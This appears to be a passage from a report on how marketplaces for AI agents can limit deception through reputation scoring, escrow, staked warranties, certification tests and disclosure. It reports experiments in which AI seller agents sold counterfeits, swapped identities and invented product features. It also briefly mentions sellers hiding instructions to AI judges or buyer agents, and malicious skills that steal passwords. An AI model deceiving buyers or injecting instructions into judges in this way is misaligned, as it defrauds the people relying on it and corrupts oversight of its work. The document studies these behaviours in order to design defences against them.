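The method scores new sellers using the record of x402 payments. A buyer agent starts with the sellers it already pays, finds their other customers, and looks at which other sellers those customers pay. The size of the payments along each route limits how much that route can add to a new seller's score. A deceiver can pay itself as often as it likes, but its false customers raise its score only if they also spend real money with sellers the buyer already uses.

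In tests on 813 buyers, manipulating the ratings under the method cost about 20% of what the buyers had spent, compared with 0.9% under a common rule that recommends whatever similar customers use. For 23.6% of buyers, the method also put the new seller they went on to pay at the top of its ranking. Ranking sellers by number of customers did so for 3.7%.

These tests measured which seller a buyer chose next and did not assess the quality of the seller's work. The protection also assumes that the deceiver runs none of the sellers the buyer already pays. It is weak for small buyers, since at 20%, misleading an agent that has spent $10 would cost $2. An honest seller with no customers gets no score, so it still has to win its first buyers without one, perhaps by charging less than its work costs.

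## Escrow, refunds and staked warranties

A bad rating reduces a seller's future sales, but it doesn't recover money the seller has already taken. Escrow holds the buyer's payment until the work arrives, and a staked warranty also puts the seller's own money at risk. Both can deter bad work from a seller that has no reputation and no plans to stay, provided someone can tell bad work from good.

### How escrow works

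In x402, payment and delivery happen in a single exchange. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) argues that this does not suit purchases that take time to deliver or may need a refund. *TessPay* (2026) objects that the buyer pays before the seller has done the work.

ERC-8183, an escrow protocol for jobs between agents, separates payment from delivery. As Gatta and colleagues describe it, a job has four steps:

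1. The buyer agent deposits the payment.
2. The seller agent delivers the work.
3. An evaluator accepts or rejects it.
4. The escrow pays the seller if the evaluator accepts, and refunds the buyer otherwise.

A deadline keeps the money from staying locked if someone fails to act. In the Commerce Payments Protocol, which Coinbase and the shopping platform Shopify introduced in 2025, the buyer can take the money back without anyone's consent once the hold expires. *SoK: Decentralized Agent Economic Infrastructure* (2026) tested a version of ERC-8183 in which the evaluator can still approve a job after the deadline if the buyer has not yet collected the refund, so the outcome depends on whose request the blockchain processes first. For a plane ticket, the escrow deadline also has to match the airline's deadline for holding the seat. Otherwise the buyer's money may stay locked after the airline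 has released the seat, or the airline may hold a seat for a buyer who already has the money back.

To see how well escrow deters cheating, take the contract review that sells for $9, costs a careful seller $6 and costs a cheat nothing. Let q be the share of worthless reviews for which buyers win a refund. An honest seller earns $3 per sale and a cheat earns 9(1 − q) on average, so honesty pays if

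3 ≥ 9(1 − q), or q ≥ 2/3.

Buyers of code might catch two thirds of worthless work by running tests, but buyers of contract reviews probably would not.

### Adding a stake

With a staked warranty, the seller makes a specific claim, such as that every notice period in its summary matches the contract, and deposits S dollars behind it. If the claim proves false, the buyer receives the stake as well as a refund. If not, the seller gets the stake back. A cheat now earns 9 − q(9 + S) on average, so honesty pays if

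q(9 + S) ≥ 6.

| Share of worthless reviews caught | Total the seller must have at risk | Stake on top of the $9 payment |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | $9 | None |
| 50% | $12 | $3 |
| 25% | $24 | $15 |
| 10% | $60 | $51 |

A seller loses its deposit if a buyer proves its claim false. Backing a true claim costs little, because the seller only goes without the deposit for a while. If the deposit is large enough, only sellers with true claims will want to offer it, so buyers can tell which claims are true.

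A staked warranty works on a first sale because a seller that cheats loses the deposit it made for that sale. A newcomer with an adequate stake could charge $9 from the start, rather than the $6 newcomers received in the earlier example. Changing its name would not recover a lost deposit. The stake also deters cheating on a seller's last sale, when ratings no longer matter.

Car auctions on eBay fit this account. Che, Katayama and colleagues found in *Warranty, Seller Reputation, and Buyer Experience* that a warranty raised the final price, but by less when the seller had a more established reputation. Professional dealers gained less from offering a warranty than private sellers did.

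Backing a claim costs more if even careful sellers make mistakes. Suppose, as in the earlier example of a seller that switches models, that a $6 model satisfies 98% of buyers and a $1 model satisfies 80%. The $1 model saves $5 per review but produces 18 more bad reviews per hundred. If buyers catch every bad review, the seller must stand to lose about $28 on each one for the $6 model to be more profitable. A seller using the $6 model would then lose an average of 56 cents per review to honest mistakes, nearly a fifth of its $3 profit.

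### A simulated market with warranties

Lei and colleagues tested staked warranties in TruthMarketTwin, the simulated market whose GPT-4o sellers often said they would abandon a damaged identity. A good product costs $4 to make, sells for $8 and is worth $12 to the buyer. A poor one costs $2 to make and is worth $4. An honest seller charges $3 for a poor product, while a deceptive seller passes it off as good for $8, which the researchers call a counterfeit. A seller therefore makes $4 on an honest sale of a good product and $6 on a counterfeit.

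In the warranty version, a seller could stake $8 on a claim of good quality. Buyers learned the true quality after buying and could pay $1 to challenge the claim. If the claim was false, the buyer received the stake and the seller ended up $2 worse off than if it had sold nothing. If buyers successfully challenge a share p of false claims, deception earns less than honesty when

6 − 8p < 4, or p > 1/4.

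The paper's appendix reaches the same threshold by dividing the $2 that a cheat saves on production by the $8 stake. That calculation compares one counterfeit with one good product, but a seller had $18 to spend on production each round, enough for nine poor products or four good ones. Nine warranted counterfeits earn 54 − 72p dollars, compared with $16 from four good products, so honesty is more profitable only if p is above about 53%. This assumes that stakes do not come out of the production budget, which is unclear from the appendix.

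Each version of the market ran five times, and the table shows the averages per run.

| | Ratings only | Ratings and warranties |
|---|---|---|
| Good products sold | 216.0 | 364.6 |
| Poor products sold honestly | 95.2 | 83.0 |
| Counterfeits sold | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Total seller profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Total buyer gain | $776 | $1,485 |

Counterfeits fell from 13% of sales to 3%. The fall is unlikely to be due to chance, because it is large compared with the variation between runs. Sellers earned more partly because they produced more. They spent about 64% of their production budgets in the ratings-only market and 92% with warranties.

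The stakes themselves may have had little effect. In both versions, total seller profit equals exactly $4 for each good product, $1 for each honestly sold poor product and $6 for each counterfeit. Buyers' totals likewise include the full $4 loss on every counterfeit. So it appears that no seller lost a stake and no buyer collected one. Perhaps sellers didn't warrant their counterfeits, or buyers didn't challenge them. The sellers' instructions explained the penalty in detail, which may have been enough to change what they sold.

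Sellers could also have avoided the penalty by selling counterfeits without a warranty. Buyers bought every product on offer in every version, so a counterfeit sold this way always earned $6. GPT-4o sellers mostly didn't do this, but a more capable model might.

Because buyers never refused a product, the experiment could not show whether warranties restore trade in good products when hidden quality has stopped it. The appendix predicts that they would. If buyers were careful and had only ratings, they would refuse every product advertised as good, so only poor ones would sell, at $3. With warranties, they would buy good products that carried one, and each sale would create $8 of value instead of $2.

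### Weaknesses in ratings, and a price war

In the ratings-only market, Lei and colleagues asked sellers every round how they would respond to five weaknesses in the rating system. These are the shares of answers that chose to exploit each one:

- **Exit:** 100% would sell poor products in a final round.
- **Re-entry:** 63% would replace a damaged identity with a new one.
- **Initial window:** 43% would sell poor products at the start, before buyers had any record to consult.
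- **Value imbalance:** 23% would cut prices to build a reputation quickly, possibly to exploit it later.
- **Reputation lag:** 16% would cheat during the delay before new ratings appeared.

The wording probably influenced these answers. For example, the re-entry question told sellers that they had collected many bad reviews through fraud, whether or not they had. The value-imbalance answer is not necessarily dishonest, and the market did not let sellers set prices. But sellers did cheat in these runs, where 26% of listings were counterfeits and sellers took a new identity about 11 times per run.

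The researchers also tried to pressure sellers by posting a message in their shared channel. Warranties reduced counterfeits from 7.4 per run to none when the message was about higher platform fees, and from 9.6 to 1.0 when it was about an urgent debt. When it was about rivals cutting prices, counterfeits fell only from 9.8 to 8.0, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Lei and colleagues suggest that warranties are weakest when competition squeezes profit margins. But they only described a price war in a message. Prices stayed fixed and every product still sold, so margins did not change. Whether warranties hold up in a real price war remains untested.

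Counterfeits also varied widely between ratings-only set-ups, from about 7 per run with the fee message to 132 with the interview questions. Several of these markets, which had no warranties, had fewer counterfeits than the market with warranties in the main comparison. The experiment therefore shows that describing a penalty can make GPT-4o sellers more honest, but it doesn't reliably show how large the effect is or how newer models would behave.

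AI sellers may not respond to a penalty even when honesty would earn them more. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that seller agents under competitive pressure invented product features in 63% to 80% of listings, despite an instruction to be honest. Sellers did not correct themselves when the prompt explained that complaints would lower their ratings. They invented much less when they received a note, sent only after their rating had fallen, that prompted them to reconsider what they were doing.

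### How people respond to warranties

Mehta, Nichols and colleagues (2025) report in *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI* that staked claims limited deception by seller agents in an experiment with 250 human participants and about 5,000 rounds of sales. Lei and colleagues describe these sellers as language models. A working paper, *Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* (2025), appears to cover the same experiment, but its sellers are seven bots with scripted strategies, such as always cheating or being honest until the last round.

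In the working paper, half of the participants bought in a market with ratings alone and half in one where some products also carried a warranty. With ratings held equal, warranted products sold an average of 0.49 units per round despite costing 20% more, compared with 0.37 for products in the ratings-only market and 0.19 for unwarranted products in the warranty market. Some of the warranted products' sales therefore came at the expense of other sellers, who may have been honest.

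New sellers benefited too. In games of seven rounds, warranted products made their first sale about 3.3 rounds sooner than unwarranted ones in the same market, and about 1.8 rounds sooner than products in the other market.

Yet buyers were worse off overall with warranties, and total sales were 11.4% lower. The researchers had set a fixed, higher price for warranted products without giving buyers more money. Some buyers also wasted fees by challenging true claims in the hope of winning the stake.

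If the sellers followed scripts, these results are good evidence of how people respond to warranties but weak evidence that warranties make AI sellers honest.

### When the marketplace pays the refund

Many marketplaces guarantee purchases themselves instead of requiring a stake from each seller. Hui, Saeedi and colleagues (2016), in *Reputation and Regulations*, studied eBay's buyer protection and estimated that it raised total welfare by 2.9%. Sellers improved their quality, and low-quality sellers left faster. The premium that buyers paid to sellers with a reputation badge also fell, presumably because buyers had less to lose by buying from a seller without one.

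A similar guarantee seems to have backfired on Eachnet, an early Chinese counterpart of eBay. In *More Trusting, Less Trust?*, Cai, Jin and colleagues (2013) explain that a guarantee can backfire by making buyers willing to pay more, which raises prices and makes cheating more profitable. If the penalty for cheating stays the same, the higher prices attract more cheats than honest sellers.

In October 2001, Eachnet began refunding cheated buyers up to 3,000 yuan, a limit high enough to cover nearly every sale. Eleven months later it cut the limit to 1,000 yuan and stopped covering the first 100 yuan. When coverage was more generous, sellers received fewer positive ratings and more official warnings for cheating, and buyers and sellers completed a smaller share of deals. Product categories with more coverage also had fewer listings and sellers. These are correlations, but they fit the theory.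 Eachnet expelled sellers with three warnings but did not fine cheats. A stake avoids this problem because the seller who cheated pays the buyer.

A guarantee can also shift sales from some sellers to others without increasing the total. Barach, Golden and Horton, in *Steering in Online Markets*, ran an experiment in an online labour market that offered money-back guarantees on selected sellers. Buyers strongly favoured those sellers, but total sales did not rise.

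### Who decides that the work was bad

Experiments with refunds and stakes usually leave out the hardest part, which is determining whether an agent did its job. Liability led every buyer to enter Erlei and Meub's one-round market for credence goods, but the rules of the game enforced it without error. The software in TruthMarketTwin had access to the true quality of every product, and the working paper used a judge that was always right. Real agent markets have no such judge. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan (2026), in *RAILS*, point out that the main protocols for agents' tools, messages and payments all assume that someone has determined whether an agent did its job, but none of them determines this itself. They propose a system that would.

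A program can check the work when the right answer is easy to define. *Decentralized Agent Economic Infrastructure* tested an escrow for jobs in which the seller computes a digital fingerprint of a document. The escrow computes the fingerprint itself and accepts the work only if the two results match. *The Agent Economy* (2026) describes such code as the agreement, the escrow holder and the court in one. But a program can check only what its test covers. It might confirm that a contract summary mentions every clause but miss an incorrect notice period.

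*TessPay* would release payment only after the seller proves cryptographically that it carried out the task, and would keep a record for later disputes. Such a record could expose a secret switch to a cheaper model by showing which model the seller ran, but it would not show whether that model read the contract correctly.

Another AI agent can judge a wider range of work. On Virtuals Protocol, a platform for AI agents, an evaluator agent assesses the work before the escrow releases the payment. An AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat in one of Vaid's programming experiments, but code is easier to check than legal text. If the judge runs on the same model as the buyer, it may miss the same mistakes. A dishonest seller could also hide instructions to the judge in the work. Some restaurants in Bansal and colleagues' experiment hid instructions to buyer agents in this way.

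A human arbitrator can read the contract and hear both sides, as Eachnet's staff did when they investigated complaints. Taking the buyer's word avoids the expense of arbitration, but lets buyers keep good work without paying for it.

The table uses assumed costs to compare these options when buyers dispute 1% of sales.

| Who decides | Typical error | Cost per dispute | Cost per sale |
|---|---|---|---|
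| A program | Accepts bad work that passes the test | 0.1 cents | 0.001 cents |
| An AI judge | Misses mistakes that the buyer's model also misses | 5 cents | 0.05 cents |
| A human arbitrator | Misjudges work outside their expertise | $20 | 20 cents |
| The buyer | Rejects good work | Nothing | Nothing |

A human arbitrator would add about 2% to the cost of a $9 review, but would add four times the price of a five-cent summary to its cost. For small payments, a marketplace could have a program or an AI judge settle most disputes and send only a few to people.

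### False complaints

A large stake gives buyers a reason to complain about good work. If buyers catch only 10% of worthless reviews, the seller must stake $60. Suppose the judge wrongly upholds one false complaint in twenty. A buyer would then gain $3 on average from each false complaint, so a $1 complaint fee would not deter it. If every buyer did this, an honest seller would lose its entire $3 profit. Buyer agents can file a complaint after every purchase with almost no effort, so they could do this on a scale that human buyers would not attempt.

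A fee above $3 would make these false complaints unprofitable, and refunding it to buyers who win their disputes would limit the burden on honest buyers. A marketplace can also penalize the complainer, as Eachnet did by warning buyers who made serious false accusations. But a warning does little to deter a buyer who can open another account, so buyers may need identities that are hard to replace as much as sellers do.

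Some complaints are honest mistakes. Yang and colleagues modelled a marketplace that receives only complaints and never finds out whether they are correct. If it lowers sellers' ratings in proportion to complaints, the mistaken ones permanently hold down honest sellers' ratings. For example, suppose 5% of an honest seller's buyers complain by mistake. Each round, the seller's rating, out of 100, falls by one point for each percentage point of complaints and recovers by a tenth of the gap between it and 100. The rating would settle at 50.

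They propose a rule that tolerates a normal level of complaints:

penalty = c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

Here D is the share of buyers who complain, and the seller loses nothing while D is below the tolerance τ. The marketplace chooses c, the strength of the penalty. The penalty also grows with the seller's rating r, at a rate set by λ, because Yang and colleagues assume that misled buyers are less likely to question a trusted seller. In their simulations, with τ at about 7.5%, this rule protected buyers better than the alternatives they compared and did not harm honest sellers.

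To set the tolerance τ, the marketplace has to know how many complaints are mistaken. It can estimate this from the sellers with the fewest complaints, but the estimate is reliable only if nearly honest sellers are the largest group. The marketplace also needs enough sales to measure a complaint rate. Applying the tolerance to stakes would therefore remove much of their advantage on a first sale, when the only evidence is a single complaint.

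### Money tied up in stakes

Stakes become expensive when faults take a long time to appear. If capital costs a seller 10% a year, locking up a $51 stake costs 42 cents for 30 days and $5.10 for a year, which is more than the $3 profit on the review. A wrong notice period can take a year to surface, so a 30-day warranty would often expire too early.

For five-cent summaries, a marketplace could check a random sample instead of waiting for complaints. Checking one summary in 500 at $5 each would cost one cent per sale. To deter a seller that could save four cents by doing poor work, the marketplace would need a stake of $20 per summary. Locking up $20 for a day costs about half a cent, so checks and stakes together would cost roughly 30% of the price. A seller of 3,000 summaries a day would need $60,000 on deposit to make $150 in daily sales.

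Many honest sellers could not raise that much. A single deposit behind many sales would tie up less money, but a cheat could use a second account to claim the deposit before its real victims did. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) adds an underwriter to the escrow. The buyer pays a premium for coverage, and the seller posts collateral before work begins. If the seller refuses, a person on the buyer's side must agree to bear the full risk before the job goes ahead. The underwriter can charge less to cover reliable sellers, but it first has to learn which ones are reliable.

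### Dishonest holders and judges

Whoever holds the payments and stakes can steal them, as the operators of several dark-web markets apparently did. Stakes make theft more tempting. With $51 staked on each $9 review, the holder can steal $60 per review, nearly seven times as much as with payments alone.

Code on a blockchain can hold the money in place of a person and release it only under fixed rules. The parties then have to trust the code, and they still need an honest evaluator for any work that the code cannot judge. *SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (2026) lists four ways to corrupt the evaluation. A seller can bribe the evaluator or secretly run it. An attacker can fill the pool of available evaluators with fake (Sybil) identities, or watch the blockchain for a new assignment and insert a dishonest evaluator before the assignment takes effect.

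Larger stakes also make larger bribes worthwhile. A cheat who stands to lose $60 would gain by paying the evaluator $50, while the evaluator may earn only a few cents for an honest decision. A marketplace could require evaluators to post stakes of their own, but it would then need someone to decide when an evaluator had judged wrongly.

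## Tests, certificates and disclosure by the marketplace

Escrow and stakes depend on someone judging the work after a sale. A marketplace can instead test a seller before it trades and publish the result, so thousands of buyers can use one careful check.

Economists describe two ways in which hidden quality can be revealed. In the first, signalling, which Michael Spence modelled in 1973, the side that knows the quality moves first. In Spence's example, a degree teaches nothing useful but takes able students less effort to earn. If the higher pay justifies that effort only for able students, employers can tell the two groups apart by their degrees. The signal works only because it is harder for the weaker type to send. A seller's unsupported claim of quality is not a signal, because every seller can make it equally easily.

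In screening, the side that doesn't know the quality moves first by offering a choice. Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz modelled this for insurance in 1976. An insurer can sell full cover at a high price and partial cover at a low one, and customers who expect few accidents will pick partial cover. A buyer of contract reviews could offer sellers either a flat $5, or $10 for correct work with a $3 penalty for mistakes. A seller that is right 95% of the time expects $9.35 from the second offer and takes it. A seller that is right 60% of the time expects only $4.80 from it, so it takes the flat $5.

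### A hidden test

A buyer can also screen sellers of some credence goods by giving them tasks whose answers it already knows. It may be unable to judge a summary of its own contract, but it can write a test contract with a ninety-day notice period and see whether the seller reports ninety days. It can also plant a flaw in a program and see whether a code-checking tool finds it.

Suppose a seller must get at least 8 of 10 hidden tasks right to pass a test. A seller that is right 95% of the time passes about 99% of the time, while one that is right 60% of the time passes about 17% of the time. The table shows how these pass rates change with longer tests.

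| Tasks | Needed to pass | Passes if right 95% of the time | Passes if right 85% | Passes if right 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 99% | 82% | 17% |
| 20 | 16 | Over 99% | 83% | 5% |
| 50 | 40 | Over 99% | 88% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 91 | 97% | 6% | Almost never |

With an 80% pass mark, extra tasks keep out the 60% seller but not the 85% seller, which meets the standard. To separate an 85% seller from a 95% seller, the marketplace has to set the pass mark between 85% and 95% and use about 100 tasks.

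Even a fairly accurate test can pass more weak agents than strong ones if most applicants are weak. If nine in ten applicants are right only 60% of the time and the rest are right 95% of the time, about 60% of those that pass the ten-task test on their first attempt are weak.

Tests also cost money. Suppose a task and its answer cost $5 to prepare, and the marketplace uses each task on ten sellers before retiring it. Each use then costs 50 cents, and a ten-task test costs $5. A buyer that wants a few five-cent summaries wouldn't pay that much, but the marketplace can charge the seller for the test.

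The fee matters because a seller that fails can try again, under a new name if necessary. The 60% seller needs six attempts on average, so it expects to spend about $30 to pass, while the 95% seller expects to spend $5.06. If passing brings in an extra $20, only the 95% seller will take the test. If passing is worth $100, the 60% seller will keep trying until it succeeds. A 20-task test at $10 an attempt would deter it, because it would then expect to spend $196. Sellers with more business gain more from passing, so they need longer tests.

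### Claims with evidence and an expiry date

Mittal's *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* proposes building such tests into the way agents advertise. Today's standard listing formats describe how to call an agent but have no field for how often it succeeds, so Mittal would add one. For example, a service that summarizes contract clauses on who must cover whose losses might claim to be right about 91% of the time. The listing would give the name, size and date of the test set behind that figure, and the model version tested. It would also state that accuracy falls on documents longer than about 8,000 tokens, or roughly 6,000 words. The claim would expire after 30 days, or as soon as the seller changed its model.

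Buyers could check the claim with hidden tasks of their own or rely on an attestation, which is a third party's signed report of how the agent did when tested. Mittal wants attesters to publish the tasks, the settings and a full transcript so that anyone can rerun the test. A public log would make invented results easier to catch. Attesters could also post a deposit that they lose if a rerun shows that their scores were inflated, and buyers could stop relying on attesters whose predictions turn out too high.

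Mittal proves that buyers can tell good sellers from weak ones if passing a test costs a good seller no more than it gains by passing, and costs a weak seller more than it gains. In the example above, the ten-task test meets this condition when passing is worth $20 but not when it is worth $100. Without proof of quality, no seller in the model pays to become reliable, because buyers could not see the improvement.

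The proof assumes that sellers know how reliable they are. But Mittal also argues that much overclaiming is sincere, because a language model can be confident and wrong about its abilities. A vendor that wrongly believes its agent is right 95% of the time will pay for the test and expect to pass. The cost of overclaiming won't deter that vendor, but failing the test may correct its belief.

Small error rates add up when agents hire other agents. If three agents each do one step of a job and each is right 85% of the time, the final answer is right only about 61% of the time (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85). If a check after each step caught half of the errors and someone corrected them, each step would be right 92.5% of the time and the final answer about 79% of the time.

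These figures assume that the agents' mistakes are unrelated. If all three fail on the same jobs, perhaps because they share a model, the chain is right 85% of the time. If no two of them fail on the same job, it is right only 55% of the time. Knowing each agent's accuracy therefore gives a buyer only a rough idea of how reliable the chain is.

Mittal offers an argument and a simulation, but no measurements of a real market. In the simulation, good sellers are right 92% of the time and weak ones 55%, and sellers stop overclaiming at the point the theory predicts. The simulation uses no language model, and its program always has access to the correct answer. It cannot show how much a real test would have to cost, or whether real vendors would respond.

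### What certifiers gain by revealing little

An independent tester has its own interests. In *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, Lizzeri (1999) showed that a monopoly certifier may profit most by revealing only whether quality exceeds a minimum standard, and can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

In an extreme case, the certifier tests nothing. Suppose reviews are worth anything from $0 to $10 to buyers, with an average of $5, and good reviews cost no more to produce than bad ones. A certifier sells a seal for $4.99 to anyone who pays. If buyers assume that only the worst sellers lack a seal, they won't pay anything for an uncertified seller's reviews, so nearly all sellers buy one. Because almost every listing then has a seal, buyers learn nothing from it and still pay $5, the average value. The certifier takes almost all of the sellers' income.

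Celik and Strausz (2026), in *Informative Certification*, study sellers that are partly unsure of their own product's quality. A certifier can reveal what a seller already believes, or run tests that produce information new to everyone, including the seller. It can do the first without any test, by selling the same empty certificate at many prices and publishing the price each seller chose. In their main example, if buyers know the sellers' beliefs, a seller that thinks its product has a 90% chance of being good can sell it for 0.81, and one that thinks the chance is 50% can sell for 0.25. Each seller pays the certifier exactly that amount, which reveals the seller's belief and leaves the seller with no profit.

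Real tests are less attractive to this certifier. A confident seller gains more from being tested than an unsure one, so the certifier would have to leave confident sellers some profit to stop them from choosing the certificates meant for others. In the main example, the certifier earns the most by running no tests. Trade then creates an average value of one third, compared with one half if everyone knew the true quality. Celik and Strausz conclude that regulators should encourage certifiers to do more testing. Their result applies to a monopoly that charges a flat fee, but it is relevant to vendors of AI agents, who may know little about how their agents perform on unfamiliar documents.

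Web seals of the 2000s provide evidence of how certifiers behave. TRUSTe sold websites a privacy seal for up to $7,999 a year. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) used automated safety tests by the company SiteAdvisor, on whose advisory board Edelman served, to compare sites that had the seal with other popular sites. SiteAdvisor gave each site a new email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed the site's programs to look for unwanted software. Of 924 sites with the seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without it.

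A seal is evidence of trustworthiness only if trustworthy sites are more likely to carry it than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's sample, about 0.17% of trustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. The gap remained when Edelman compared only sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail the tests.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the finding, replying that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Part of the disagreement is about what the seal meant. TRUSTe's rules covered privacy policies, and a site could follow them while sending its users hundreds of emails a week. Edelman argues that users read the seal as a sign of good conduct in general.

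TRUSTe's enforcement was weak. It had reportedly revoked two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none of them required a member to change anything. Removing a member would also have meant losing that member's fee.

The seal's early members may have made it valuable to later, less trustworthy ones. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. Edelman judged past members by their later conduct, so the trend is approximate, but it is consistent with users learning slowly and still trusting a seal after its standards have fallen. A certifier could profit from its old reputation in the same way if shopping agents give heavy weight to a marketplace's badge, as they did in Allouah and colleagues' tests.

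A competing seal, BBBOnLine, examined applicants more closely. Only 3 of its 287 sites were untrustworthy, but the numbers are too small to be sure that its sites were better than average. Strictness made the seal hard to expand. Applicants faced delays, BBBOnLine reported only 631 certificates in total, and it later closed the programme to new applicants. Lizzeri showed that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure, but here the lax certifier attracted more sites.

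### Malicious listings in public registries

Public registries of "skills" show what happens when marketplaces for agents check their listings. A skill is a package of instructions and code that an agent installs to do a new kind of task. Audits of these registries mostly look for malicious skills, such as those that steal passwords, so they are better evidence about fraud than about ordinary poor quality.

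ClawHub, the skill registry of the agent framework OpenClaw, had a serious problem with malicious skills early in 2026. *SkillSieve* (2026) cites an audit of 2,857 skills there that produced 341 malicious findings, 335 of them from a single campaign. Liu, Chen and colleagues examined 98,380 skills in two other registries that did no vetting (*Do Not Mention This to the User*, 2026). An automated search found 4,287 suspicious skills. The researchers ran these in isolation, reviewed the 762 that behaved suspiciously, and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the total. One party was behind 54% of the malicious skills, and the registries removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.

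In February 2026, OpenClaw responded to the problems on ClawHub by announcing that the malware-scanning service VirusTotal would automatically check every skill published there. ClawHub automatically approves skills classified as benign and flags suspicious ones, according to The Hacker News (2026). The maintainers warned that scanning was "not a silver bullet", TechInformed reported.

Malicious skills still appear in registries that advertise security checks. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026, *MalSkills*) collected 150,108 different skills from seven registries. Their detection tool flagged 620, and manual review confirmed 400 as malicious, although the registries had not yet responded to the reports. Three of the registries, including ClawHub, already advertised security checks, and they held 262 of the 400. Malicious skills made up about 0.26% of listings in those three and 0.22% in the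 other four. The checks may still have helped, because they may already have removed many bad skills, and attackers may prefer the better-known registries.

Scanners also raise false alarms. On a test set of 100 malicious and 100 harmless skills, a scanner from the technology company Cisco caught 96% of the malicious skills it gave a clear verdict on, but flagged 23% of the harmless ones. Wang and colleagues' own tool caught 92% and wrongly flagged 5%. Another scanner caught only 4%. Malicious skills are so rare that nearly all of the 150,108 skills are harmless, so a false-alarm rate of 5% would mean about 7,500 wrongly flagged skills. The actual number was 220, so the harmless skills in the test set were probably harder to recognize as harmless than typical ones. *Context Matters* (2026) notes that a high share of flagged skills can mean either many malicious skills or many false alarms.

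A few accounts publish much of the malicious material. *MalSkillBench* (2026) collected 703 confirmed malicious skills from ClawHub and traced them to 50 accounts, an average of 14 each. Removing one account can therefore take down many bad listings, but its owner can return if new accounts are easy to open.

Carelessness is more common than malice. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) found serious security weaknesses in 5.2% of 31,132 skills collected in December 2025. The true share may be higher, because the study could not include skills that had already disappeared. According to TechInformed, the security company Snyk found critical flaws in 283 of 3,984 skills on ClawHub, or about 7%.

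Buyers can reduce their risk by choosing well-known skills. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) found almost no critical problems among the 100 most popular skills on the registry Skills.sh, while its detectors for critical problems flagged up to 10.9% of all skills on ClawHub. The comparison is uneven because the samples come from different registries and only the Skills.sh sample was limited to popular skills. Up to 9% of the popular skills still had weaknesses that an attacker could use.

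In Wang and colleagues' collection, 0.27% of skills are malicious, far below the 40% of deceptive listings that closed the contract-review market when buyers accepted everything. But a bad purchase in that market cost the buyer at most a few dollars more than the price, while a malicious skill can steal passwords. If a skill is worth $10 and stolen passwords would cost its user $5,000, the expected loss from installing a skill at random is $13.50, more than the skill is worth. A small share of malicious listings can therefore stop careful buyers from using unknown sellers.

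None of these audits measured how well harmless skills do their jobs. A scanner can establish that a contract-summary skill does not steal files, but the skill may still get the notice period wrong.

### When silence reveals quality

A marketplace might not need to force sellers to publish test results. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that sellers may disclose their quality voluntarily if buyers can verify what they disclose. Suppose four equally common kinds of agent score 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% on a standard test, and sellers can publish their scores free of charge:

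1. If nobody publishes, buyers expect the average score of 75%.
2. Sellers with 90% gain by publishing, which lowers the average among silent sellers to 70%.
3. Sellers with 80% then gain by publishing, and the average falls to 65%.
4. Sellers with 70% publish too, and buyers infer that anyone still silent scored 60%.

When buyers can verify a seller's score, the step-by-step exit that closes Akerlof's market instead reveals every seller's quality, because a weak seller cannot simply claim a score of 90%.

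The process can stop early if some sellers have no score. Suppose half of each kind have never taken the test, and buyers cannot tell them from sellers that are hiding a result. Untested sellers average 75%. If tested sellers with 60% and 70% also disclose nothing, the average for all sellers without a published score is about 72%. A seller with 70% therefore looks better if it hides its score. Many vendors of AI agents have probably never measured their agents' accuracy, so vendors with low scores can pass as untested.

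Sellers can also choose which results to publish. If a seller that is right 60% of the time takes five ten-task tests, it has about a 60% chance of scoring at least 8 out of 10 on at least one, and can then publish only that score. *When Life Gives You AI* describes how AI companies can highlight favourable benchmarks and say little about limitations. Similarly, evidence from food labels shows that makers of healthier products disclose more often than others. Mandatory labels shifted demand by making unfavourable information visible.

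A marketplace that handles the calls between agents can publish performance figures for all sellers, so that disclosure is no longer the sellers' choice. It can log how often each agent returns an answer, how often buyers demand refunds, and how the agent performs on hidden tasks. Unlike ratings, the log doesn't depend on buyers to write reviews. It would have exposed the contact database in Tang and colleagues' tool market.

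ClawHub's listings can already show downloads, user reports and scan results, according to OpenClaw's *Security + Moderation*. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* describes the audits as strong safety signals but not a guarantee. These records concern safety and popularity, so a buyer still cannot see how often a skill gives the right answer.

A marketplace that earns a fee on every sale may be as reluctant to publish poor records as to remove fake reviews. Published figures can also lead sellers to avoid risky work. *When Life Gives You AI* notes that restaurant hygiene grades improved kitchens, but that public report cards in healthcare also led providers to select less risky patients. An agent with a published success rate might likewise refuse long contracts. To prevent this, the marketplace could publish separate success rates for easy and hard jobs, and count refusals separately from errors.

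### How people used labels on AI systems

The main experiment in *When Life Gives You AI* tested how much disclosure helps buyers. Each of 330 participants made 30 decisions about skin images, loan applications and possibly fake hotel reviews. They could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons 15%. The researchers expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own. Participants earned 30 coins, worth ten US cents, for each correct decision.

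The ten systems included three, six or nine lemons. With no disclosure, participants saw only the systems' names. With partial disclosure they also saw an accuracy label, which was low for two thirds of the lemons but high for the rest. Full disclosure added the quality of the data behind each system, which exposed every lemon. The researchers tested full disclosure only in markets with nine lemons.

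The value of the accuracy label depends on how many lemons there are. The table shows how often a participant could expect a correct decision by picking at random from all systems, or from only those with a high accuracy label.

| Lemons among ten systems | Any system | High accuracy label only |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% |
| 9 | 23% | 34% |

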